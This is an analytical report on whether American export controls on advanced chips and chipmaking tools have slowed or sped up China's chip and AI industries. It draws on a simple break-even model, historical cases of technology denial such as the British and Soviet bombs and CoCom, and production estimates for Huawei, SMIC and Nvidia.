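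Engineers also lose contact with people who know more than they do. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) find in *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector* that chipmaking knowledge crosses borders, probably through the designers who order chips and the firms that supply the factories, and they point out that companies can choose to withhold it. Irwin and Klenow's results suggest how much learning could be lost. A memory maker learned three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip another firm made, so if foreign firms made 30 chips for every one of its own, it would learn ten times as much from theirs in total.

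*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese firms on the American Entity List with similar unlisted ones. Listing cut a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, whereas Liu and colleagues found a 41.3% increase after the 2007 rule.

The two results can be reconciled because the 2007 rule restricted particular goods, while the Entity List targets whole firms and deters Americans from doing research with them. Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners patented somewhat more. Both studies also found more patents from the firms or fields that supply whatever the US had restricted. Losing a product therefore seems to encourage firms to invent, while losing expert collaborators seems to hold them back.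 The American chip restrictions have limited access to both products and expertise, since the 2022 rules also limited the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

Scale is another difficulty. Khan and Flynn counted 94 companies that made or planned to make chips at 180 nanometres or better, but only three at 5 nanometres, then the most advanced generation. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion, so its owner needed enormous sales to recover the money. TSMC can spread that cost over customers around the world. Chinese chipmakers have gained their home market but have little chance of selling advanced chips elsewhere while those chips remain worse than their competitors'.

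Developers also need more chips and more electricity when the chips are weaker. Geopolitical Monitor estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers about 40% of the performance of Nvidia's older H100, so a developer needs about two and a half of them to match one H100. Huawei makes up the difference by linking 384 chips into a single machine, which uses much more electricity for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, but making the extra chips takes up capacity in a factory that may already be running at its limit.

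Finally, AI research needs compute. Researchers test many ideas in small training runs before they commit to a large one, so a shortage of chips means fewer experiments as well as smaller models. The shortage also grows if the legal limit stays the same while chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that the 2025 limits held Chinese buyers to performance that Nvidia had passed in 2020. The looser limit of January 2026 allowed performance that Nvidia had passed in 2024. If AI helps to design chips, as its developers hope, weaker AI will slow the chip programme too.

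### Banning chips and banning the tools to make them

A chip ban raises demand for domestic chips, while a tool ban limits their supply. A government can impose either without the other, which gives four possible policies:

| | Tools on sale | Tools banned |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips on sale** | Domestic makers can expand but must compete with Nvidia | Domestic makers have few customers and little means to expand |
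| **Chips banned** | Domestic makers have customers and can expand to serve them | Domestic makers have customers but struggle to serve them |

Banning chips while selling tools is the worst choice if the aim is to avoid speeding up the rival's chip industry. More than two years before the October 2022 rules, Khan and Flynn recommended that the United States and its allies do the reverse, refusing China the most important tools but still selling it chips for peaceful commercial use. Chinese factories would then lack both the machines and the customers. Khan and Flynn estimated that this would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%, but they assumed a ban on a much broader range of lithography machines than governments have banned. ITIF also supports tool controls and opposes most chip controls, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing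 rod than the fish".

Chipmaking tools are also easier to police than chips. CSIS points out that the tools are heavy and made in small numbers, and that buyers need help installing and maintaining them, whereas smugglers can hide chips inside ordinary servers.

A ban on chipmaking tools gives domestic toolmakers the same captive market that a chip ban gives domestic chipmakers, so it may backfire in the same way, one step further up the supply chain. That should take longer, because a chip factory needs dozens of different kinds of machine, some of them among the hardest in the world to build. Banning only the tools also leaves chips on sale, which gives the rival's AI developers more compute straight away. It was easier to treat that as harmless in 2020, when Khan and Flynn were writing. Someone who now worries mainly about the rival's AI in the next few years will want to ban the chips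 too, even if that makes the Chinese chip industry stronger later.

### When would a ban break even?

Some invented figures show how long "later" might be. Suppose that under open trade a state gets 100 units of new compute in the first year (year 0), and that this grows by 60% a year. Under a ban it gets only 10 units, all from domestic factories, but these grow by 100% a year. Annual supply is equal when

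100 × 1.6^t = 10 × 2^t

Dividing both sides by 10 × 1.6^t gives 10 = 1.25^t, so t = ln 10 / ln 1.25, or about 10.3 years. If domestic supply grows by 150% a year, the two are equal after about 5.2 years.

| Year | Open trade, that year | Ban, that year | Open trade, total so far | Ban, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 320 | 2,630 | 630 |
| 10 | 10,995 | 10,240 | 29,154 | 20,470 |
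| 11 | 17,592 | 20,480 | 46,746 | 40,950 |
| 12 | 28,147 | 40,960 | 74,893 | 81,910 |

Total supply takes longer to catch up than annual supply because the state first has to make up all the earlier shortfalls. In the table, annual supply under the ban is ahead by year 11, but total supply is not ahead until year 12. With domestic growth of 150%, total supply moves ahead in year 7. The total matters because chips last for several years and researchers build on earlier experiments.

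The result depends heavily on how fast domestic supply grows. If a tool ban cuts that growth from 100% to 70% a year, annual supply takes about 38 years to catch up, and at 60% it never does. Even assuming 100% growth is generous, since doubling every year for ten years means making about a thousand times as much. Leaks strengthen the critics' case because the ban then removes less supply to begin with. If smuggling, renting and licensed sales bring in another 30 units that also grow by 60% a year, annual supply catches up after 8.7 years, provided that domestic makers keep growing just as fast despite the competition.

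Whether the backfire matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. By the end of year 5, the state under the ban has had less than a quarter of the compute it would have had under open trade. If AI that could shift the balance of power arrives around then, the ban will have worked, and the domestic industry's faster growth will come too late to change that. By year 15, however, the state is getting nearly three times as much new compute each year as it would have under open trade. According to the Internet Governance Project, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule rested on the belief that superintelligence was imminent. The group rejects that belief and expects the advantage to go to whichever country uses AI most widely across its economy, which could take decades.

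## What happened when states were denied strategic technology before?

Most states that lost access to a strategic technology kept trying to get it, and several had it within a decade. The denial did not necessarily make them faster, since most had started beforehand and would probably have carried on anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have done with open access, but the dates of their decisions often give a fair idea.

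### Britain's bomb after the McMahon Act

Britain and Canada helped the United States build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to pass atomic secrets to any other country. Cooperation was already declining when the act took effect on 1 January 1947, according to UK Defence Journal.

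Britain was already moving towards its own bomb. A government committee had judged one feasible in 1941, British scientists had worked at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, and in December 1945 ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium. On 8 January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build the weapon. The UK Government's *What's the context?* (2022) says they knew the country's finances were desperate, but the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, were determined to have a British bomb. Britain tested one off Australia on 3 October 1952, nearly six years after the decision.

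American designs and materials would surely have made this quicker, so the act delayed the British bomb. It probably also made the British programme larger and more independent. In 1949 the two governments discussed a deal in which America would have made most of the bombs and supplied some to Britain, but the talks collapsed early in 1950 after Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, was exposed as a Soviet spy. A blog essay, Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), argues that close cooperation on weapons continued in practice throughout. If that is right, the act delayed Britain less than its wording suggests.

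Canada had also joined the wartime project and lost access on the same day as Britain, but it never built a bomb. Its government had announced in December 1945 that it had no intention of doing so. The McMahon Act may have strengthened Britain's resolve to build a bomb, but it did not make Canada want one.

### The Soviet bomb

The United States withheld even more from the Soviet Union. It tried to keep the wartime bomb project secret from Stalin, and it joined Britain in buying up uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and elsewhere to keep it from others. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb.

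Soviet scientists began small-scale work on an atomic bomb in 1943, with help from spies. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb an overriding priority and put Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, in charge. The first test came four years later, on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, based on information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. He also reports that uranium seized in Germany in 1945 saved the project about a year. American denial therefore seems to have worked for a while on uranium ore, but it failed to keep the design secret.

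There is little sign that the denial sped up the Soviet programme. The crash programme was a response to the American bomb itself. Holloway doubts that Stalin would have given up on a Soviet bomb even if Washington had told him openly about the American project.

### Haste and accidents in the plutonium plants

The Soviet plutonium works in the Urals, later known as Mayak, had a terrible safety record from the start. In January 1949 the first production reactor was leaking so badly that its operators had to take out the entire load of uranium, about 39,000 pieces. The safe way was to drop the pieces out of the bottom, but that would have ruined many of them, and the plant had no second load. Workers instead pulled them out from above and put the usable ones back in, and many received large doses of radiation. Reactor workers that year received about 90 rem on average, three times the plant's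 own annual limit. The plant also emptied radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers downstream got their drinking water.

Western buying partly caused the uranium shortage, so denial probably did contribute to the decision to save the fuel. But the work was hurried because Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly, and managers who missed his deadlines had reason to fear for their lives. American conduct also suggests that denial was a secondary cause. In 1945, when nobody was denying the United States anything, wartime urgency and secrecy were enough to lead the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, to release hundreds of thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air.

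Britain's worst nuclear accident is more closely connected with denial. In October 1957 one of the plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The government had been pressing for the reactors to produce tritium for a hydrogen bomb, as well as plutonium, and engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel containers to increase output. Ministers were in a hurry because a ban on testing seemed likely and because they hoped a hydrogen bomb would persuade Congress to restore cooperation. After the fire the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, held back the inquiry's full report because he feared it would make Congress less willing to do so.

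The Americans had also kept British scientists away from Hanford, even during the war. The British therefore had to learn largely for themselves how graphite stores energy under radiation, and the fire began during a routine operation to release that energy. Denying a state a dangerous technology can also deny it the experience needed to run that technology safely. This matters less for chip restrictions, because they don't stop Chinese developers from reading published research on AI safety. It would matter more if the United States also restricted contact between researchers.

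### Soviet computers under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The controls covered advanced computers, the machines to make them and much else. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) points out that they were fairly easy to enforce because the two blocs traded little and the Soviet bloc had largely isolated itself.

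Soviet engineers built respectable computers in the 1960s, but programs written for one model mostly would not run on another. IBM solved this problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of large and small machines that all ran the same software. The Soviet government decided to copy it. The CIA dated the final decision to 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about five years earlier, which would be soon after IBM announced the machines. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the Moscow institute leading the project was already noting the System/360's strengths in 1966.

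The first Ryad ("row" or "series") computers, the Soviet bloc's copies of IBM's System/360, went into production in 1972, by which time IBM had moved on to its next family. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Goodman and Davis, 1978) describes Ryad as in effect a reverse engineering of the System/360, backward by Western standards but still important. CoCom gave the Soviet bloc a reason to build such machines itself, since it could not count on buying them. But IBM's design was attractive because so much software had already been written for it, and that would have been true without CoCom.

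Researchers dispute whether CoCom slowed the Soviets down. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, find no substantial evidence that it had much effect. They note that the technology gap persisted even as Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and they blame the Soviet economy for it. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, largely agree, explaining that factory managers had production quotas to meet and that time spent on new equipment put those quotas at risk. Managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say which way to turn it, how many times, and that both hands were needed.

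Others give CoCom more credit. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". In 1978, the Pentagon official who ran the controls estimated that those on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated, partly from documents that a KGB officer had given to the West, that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both estimates, reported by Lind and Mastanduno, come from people with an interest in stricter controls, and such lead times are rough at best. If the second is even roughly right, better access to foreign technology sped up Soviet progress, and a tighter embargo would have slowed it more.

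That is compatible with Levin and colleagues' finding that the gap never closed, since it may have narrowed during the years of leaks and détente while the West stayed ahead. Neither account gives much evidence that denial spurred Soviet computing. Levin and colleagues note that Soviet analysts saw the danger of depending on foreign technology, but that this didn't lead to reform.

### Nuclear sanctions and the programmes that never started

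India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to restrict sales of the plants that can make bomb material. Between 1976 and 1978 the US Congress passed laws that denied aid or nuclear trade to countries that sought such plants or refused inspections.

Several states had nuclear weapons programmes or were considering them. In 1976, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, under heavy American pressure, and Taiwan agreed to stop similar work soon afterwards. Pakistan had started its programme in 1972 and kept going. When France withdrew from a contract for a plutonium plant, Pakistan relied instead on uranium centrifuges, which the engineer A. Q. Khan copied from designs he had taken from the Netherlands. The United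 States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help there. Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, so sanctions look less effective than they are when judged only by the states they were imposed on. States that depended on the United States for trade or protection had a lot to lose, and most of them did not start programmes once the threat became credible in the late 1970s. The governments that went ahead were inward-looking and had little to lose, and sanctions seldom stopped them. Miller supports this with a statistical study of countries between 1950 and 2000 and with histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.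 According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

This is an example of selection bias, which arises when the cases a researcher sees differ systematically from the rest. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, makes the same criticism of research on sanctions generally. The error can be large. Suppose that 20 governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 12 of them, and the other eight start anyway. Sanctions then stop one of the eight. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find a success rate of one in eight, though the policy deterred or stopped 13 of the 20.

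But the policy's effect is also easy to overstate. If ten of the 12 governments would have dropped the idea for other reasons, the policy prevented only three programmes. This is a problem for Miller's argument, because the countries most exposed to American sanctions were often under American military protection and so had less need of a bomb. The Soviet Union also discouraged its allies from building one. Even so, in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, reviewers of Miller's later book generally agree that he has shown something important about why the effects of sanctions are hard to see.

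China's chip programme was well under way before 2022, so the relevant part of Miller's result is that sanctions rarely halted nuclear programmes already in progress. Sanctions could still have delayed those programmes, which the study doesn't measure. His finding on deterrence supports chip restrictions less than it first appears to. Governments under nuclear sanctions could also restore trade by stopping their programmes, whereas the American chip rules specify no comparable step that China could take to get EUV machines.

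*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) adds a reason to keep selling civil nuclear technology. A country with a civil nuclear industry has more of the skills needed to build a bomb, but outsiders are also more likely to notice secret weapons work there, and sanctions would hurt it more. A supplier that keeps trading can threaten to stop. That influence may not last, however. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) think American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective as the balance of power shifts and the United States becomes more divided at home.

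### Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers

In early 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which it suspected of using earlier machines for nuclear weapons research. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), had built Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, and had been planning to upgrade it with newer Intel chips.

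In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world rankings. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and used only Chinese-designed processors. Critics of export controls have cited it ever since as the classic example of such controls backfiring.

TaihuLight would almost certainly have been built without the ban, though the ban may have brought it some extra support in its last year of development. Sixteen months is far too short to design a new processor, have it made and build a giant computer out of 40,960 of them. The Sunway family of processors, developed by a different group from the one at NUDT, went back about a decade, and an earlier Chinese supercomputer had used one in 2011.

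Tianhe-2 is a better test because the ban directly affected its upgrade, which NUDT had planned for 2015. NUDT replaced the blocked Intel parts with its own accelerator chip, which it had already begun developing, and the upgraded machine entered the rankings in 2018. The ban therefore seems to have brought a Chinese chip into use sooner while delaying the upgrade by around three years. TaihuLight's slow memory was left out of the headlines. On a test that depends on moving data around, the machine reached less than 1% of its theoretical speed.

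The ban also failed to stop all sales. Lind and Mastanduno report that NUDT obtained Intel's Xeon chips for its supercomputers despite being blacklisted, and they quote the analyst Gregory Allen, who calls the ban "completely ineffective" at stopping sales through shell companies. If NUDT could still get Intel's chips, some of the delay may have had causes other than the ban.

### American satellites after 1999

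Chinese rockets launched American-built communications satellites in the 1990s. After one crashed in 1996, American companies helped investigate the failure, and Congress concluded that the companies had given away knowledge useful for missiles. It put commercial satellites and their parts under the same export rules as weapons, starting in March 1999. In practice, this stopped Chinese rockets from launching any satellite with American parts.

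China was already building its own satellites and selling cheap launches. It lost nearly all its foreign launch customers for several years because almost every Western satellite contained American parts. European manufacturers then designed satellites without American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. China's new generation of large communications satellites had failures in orbit in 2006 and 2008 but later became reliable.

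Meanwhile, American manufacturers' share of world satellite revenue fell from nearly two-thirds in the late 1990s to around 40% in the years after the change. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2025), it later recovered to about 50% because of other policies on commercial space. Congress allowed looser rules for most buyers in 2013 but kept the ban on China. The denial delayed China's launch business, but it also made it profitable for Europeans to replace the American parts, which they could do because Europe could already make nearly everything a satellite needs.

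### When denial delayed and when it spurred

None of these cases clearly shows that denial helped a state reach its target capability sooner, but several show that it brought forward a domestic substitute, such as NUDT's accelerator chip or the European satellites.

| Case | Under way before the denial? | Ways around it | What counted as success | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bomb | Yes | Wartime experience | A working bomb | Delay, greater independence |
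| Soviet bomb | Yes, on a small scale | Spies, captured uranium | A working bomb | Some delay |
| Soviet computers | Yes | Theft, illegal sales, exceptions | Keeping up with IBM | Disputed, probably some delay |
| Nuclear programmes after 1976 | In some states | Smuggling, stolen designs | A working bomb | Fewer new programmes |
| Chinese supercomputers | Yes | Shell companies, Chinese chips | A top-ranked machine | Delay to one machine, earlier use of a Chinese chip |
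| Chinese satellite business | Yes | European suppliers | Reliable satellites and paying customers | Delay, American sales lost |

How governments responded to denial depended largely on how much they already wanted the technology. Denial slowed determined governments but did not discourage them, while governments that could do without the technology, such as South Korea's, could be persuaded to stop pursuing it. China belongs with the determined governments because it was trying to build an advanced chip industry years before 2022.

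The number of suppliers also matters, partly because one supplier's cheating encourages others to cheat. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. It then sold them with a Norwegian partner, and the Soviet navy used them to make much quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's members also applied for more and more exemptions, with thousands of applications each year during the 1970s. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so it has no competitor whose sales could give it the same excuse.

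The bomb programmes succeeded quickly partly because an old design was good enough. The Soviet design of 1949 was four years out of date, but it still ended the American monopoly. A state could also make bombs in small numbers at almost any cost. A computer industry, by contrast, has to make thousands of reliable machines from thousands of parts, and do so again every few years. If the best computers double in performance every two years, a copy that arrives eight years late has a sixteenth of the power of the newest one, and the copier can work very hard without narrowing the gap.

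Advanced chips keep improving in the same way and are harder to make than anything on CoCom's lists, so history suggests that denying them should mostly cause delay. The main reason to doubt this is that China differs from the Soviet Union. Levin and colleagues thought in 2023 that Chinese research had some of the same faults as Soviet research, including weak links between universities and business. In 2025, Lind and Mastanduno pointed to solar panels, batteries and telecommunications, in which Chinese firms adopted foreign technology and then overtook the firms that had developed it. Their account is the better guide to Chinese industry in general, but none of those products depended, as advanced chips do, on a machine that only one company in the world can make.

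AI may also resemble the atomic bomb more than chips do. A state that stays years behind in chips could still reach a particular dangerous capability, such as a model able to disable power grids. If the capability matters in itself, reaching it late and at great expense would be enough.

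## Have the controls sped up China's chip industry?

China has moved to its own chips and chipmaking tools faster since 2022, and the American controls are probably a large part of the reason. The controls have also limited how good those chips are and how many China can make. It is hard to say how much of the change they caused, because the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the controls began.

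### The push before 2022

In 2015, a year after setting up its first national chip fund, the Chinese government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to replace imports in chips and other advanced industries. CSIS cites an estimate that $150 billion of public money has gone into the effort, nearly three times what Congress authorised in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The plan called for Chinese factories to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. Before the controls, Chinese makers of chipmaking tools held only 10–15% of their home market because few chip factories wanted their machines.

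Huawei came under pressure earlier than the rest of the industry. In 2019 the United States cut it off from American technology because officials feared that its good, cheap equipment would become the basis of the world's 5G networks, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In 2020 Washington stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. That ended production of an early model of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and in 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

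Without the ban, Huawei would have had little reason to leave TSMC, whose factories were better. The ban therefore gave SMIC an important customer and probably led China to make advanced chips sooner. But it held back chips designed in China, because Huawei's could have been faster if TSMC had still been making them.

### Money and rules since 2022

*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) says that the third national chip fund, launched in May 2024, steered money towards SMIC and Chinese toolmakers, and that Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers. Jordamøn writes a newsletter under a pseudonym, so the claim about data centres needs firmer support. But it fits with other reports, such as one from CSIS that the industry ministry told telecoms companies in 2024 to remove every foreign chip from their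 networks by 2027.

Investors have moved in the same direction. Morgan Stanley looked at 229 companies that listed on the Star Market, Shanghai's stock exchange for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. Firms working on parts of the supply chain where China depends on foreign suppliers became much more common among new listings, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*.

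The best sign that this effort has changed anything is in chipmaking tools. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the Made in China 2025 target of 30%. Chinese factories had not switched to Chinese machines despite years of subsidies, so the fear of losing foreign suppliers explains the jump better than money alone.

The jump is weaker evidence of technical progress. CSIS thinks the gains probably come from machines for older kinds of chip. For example, the toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, which make chips several generations older than those AI developers want. Chinese factories were also expanding so quickly that many American toolmakers sold more to China than before, though they would have sold even more if the factories had not been avoiding their machines.

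### What the factories produce

China's official statistics, one of the few sources of measured results, show that chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, the first drop in several years. The controls can't have caused much of that decline, since the main rules arrived in October and demand for chips was already slowing.

SMIC reported capacity equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are printed) a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to Global Times. That total covers all kinds of chip, and the most advanced lines, which AI chips need, are a small part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), SMIC aims to increase its capacity at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Such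 lines normally use twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of eight-inch ones, so 20,000 of them would be about 4% of SMIC's present total. The increase is still only planned, and SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 vary by a factor of two. McGuire collects several:

- The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year.
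- People familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a chip, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Many of the dies may have come from Taiwan's TSMC, which illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that stock could have supplied almost 1.5 million chips if every die worked. That is several times the highest of these estimates for 2025. Huawei's output up to 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what SMIC can do.

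The figures for 2026 are mostly targets. Bloomberg's sources gave figures of 600,000 910C chips, about twice the number for 2025, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds, including stock, according to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*. By May 2026 Huawei was reportedly aiming for about 750,000 of the newer 950PR chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders already received. In September Huawei said it had installed more than 1,000 clusters of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each cluster has the standard 384 chips, the total is at least 384,000, which is believable given the production estimates.

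Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that prices for the 950PR chip rose by about 20% in the spring and that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up. The ban on Nvidia's chips therefore can't add much more to Huawei's sales for now. Extra customers may push up Huawei's prices and pay for future factories, but they can't increase the number of chips it makes this year.

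### Memory and lithography

Two shortages hold production back, and the controls target both. The first is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that Chinese companies are making HBM2 and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026, and it describes them as catching up rapidly. Nvidia's H200, already two generations behind the company's best chips, uses the later HBM3e. Huawei has also turned to its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Neither development shows how much memory China can produce, which matters more than who has a working sample.

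Scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV lithography machine. CSIS says that former ASML engineers assembled it using parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. If the report is right, China has reached this stage sooner than many people expected, and probably no one would have built such a machine from spare parts if ASML had been free to sell China a new one. But chipmakers need machines that print thousands of wafers a week with very few faults, and a laboratory prototype can be years away from that.

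Huawei meanwhile hopes to do without EUV. It plans to stack layers of circuits so that signals have less distance to travel, a design it calls LogicFolding. Brookings reports Huawei's claim that by 2031 this will match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation, though outsiders can't yet check it.

### Huawei against Nvidia

In discussions of the controls, people often quote an estimate that Huawei will make about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both figures come from McGuire's CFR analysis, which he published after Trump's decision of December 2025 to allow H200 sales, and which argues against that decision. He multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the advertised performance of each chip. The well-known percentages belong to what he calls his aggressive case, in which Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect:

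| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire's median case halves the number of Huawei chips for each year, and Huawei's share then falls from under 3% to 1%. Huawei makes more chips, but its share shrinks because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. He estimates that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

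The chips Huawei announced for 2026 have less raw processing power than its 910C. McGuire suspects this is because SMIC is struggling to make good chips in large numbers. Another possible reason is that Huawei built one of them, the 950PR, mainly for running trained models, which needs less raw power than training them. According to Tom's Hardware, the 950PR was the first Chinese AI chip to handle a compressed number format that makes running models cheaper.

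Published production plans give little support for a much higher estimate. The 1.6 million dies that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026 would make at most 800,000 chips with two dies each, well under the two million in McGuire's aggressive case. The best argument that he is too pessimistic is that Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 960. He assumed that it would arrive in the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei now says it will be ready in the first quarter, with twice the performance. Even if all four million chips in his aggressive case for 2027 were 960s, each twice as powerful as the chips he assumed, Huawei's output would be about 4% of Nvidia's instead of 2%. Peddie also reports a smaller change than Huawei does, saying that only the training version will be three quarters early.

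Including chipmakers other than Huawei and Nvidia doesn't narrow China's gap with the US. McGuire calculates that 300,000 chips from Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon would add about 12% to Huawei's total computing power for 2025, while Google's chips would add about 34% to Nvidia's. Huawei links many chips into one machine, which lets a developer tackle bigger jobs, but the total is still the number of chips multiplied by the computing power of each.

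TrendForce, a market research firm, projects that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. This sounds much better for China than the previous estimate, but the two are compatible. Chinese chipmakers can take half of the market just because Nvidia has left it, even if their customers end up with much less computing power than they wanted.

McGuire's comparison is good evidence that China is far behind, but it doesn't establish whether the controls sped up China's chip industry. In his aggressive scenario, Huawei's output rises fivefold in two years but still falls further behind Nvidia's. That growth could well be faster than it would have been under open trade, but judging this requires knowing how much Huawei would have made without the controls. Nvidia also supplies most of the world, so 4% of its output is not the same as 4% of the computing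 power in the United States.

### Why China turned down Nvidia's chips

In the summer of 2025 Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, but Chinese officials, citing security concerns, told companies not to buy it. Jordamøn reports that Chinese customs officers received orders to block the H200 in January 2026, the same month the United States changed its rules to allow sales. Brookings found that by mid-May Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies. Later that month, Semafor reported that China had banned imports of some Nvidia chips.

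China later let in a few of the chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. That figure covers the whole Hopper family, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Republic World reports that several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

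The refusal meant giving up a lot of computing power. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that a 910C does 60% of the work of an H100, though Geopolitical Monitor puts it at 40%. The H200 is at least as good as the H100, so on the 60% figure the chips in Hong Kong could do the work of about a million 910Cs, which is Huawei's output for 2026 in McGuire's median case.

Many observers think the controls led Beijing to refuse American chips. Brookings argues that after Washington's reversals on the H20, Chinese officials expected the United States to block the H200 too once Chinese companies had built good models on it. The order of events supports this account. Chinese companies reportedly bought about a million H20s in 2024, long after the first controls, and Beijing turned against the chip only after Washington had banned it and then allowed it again.

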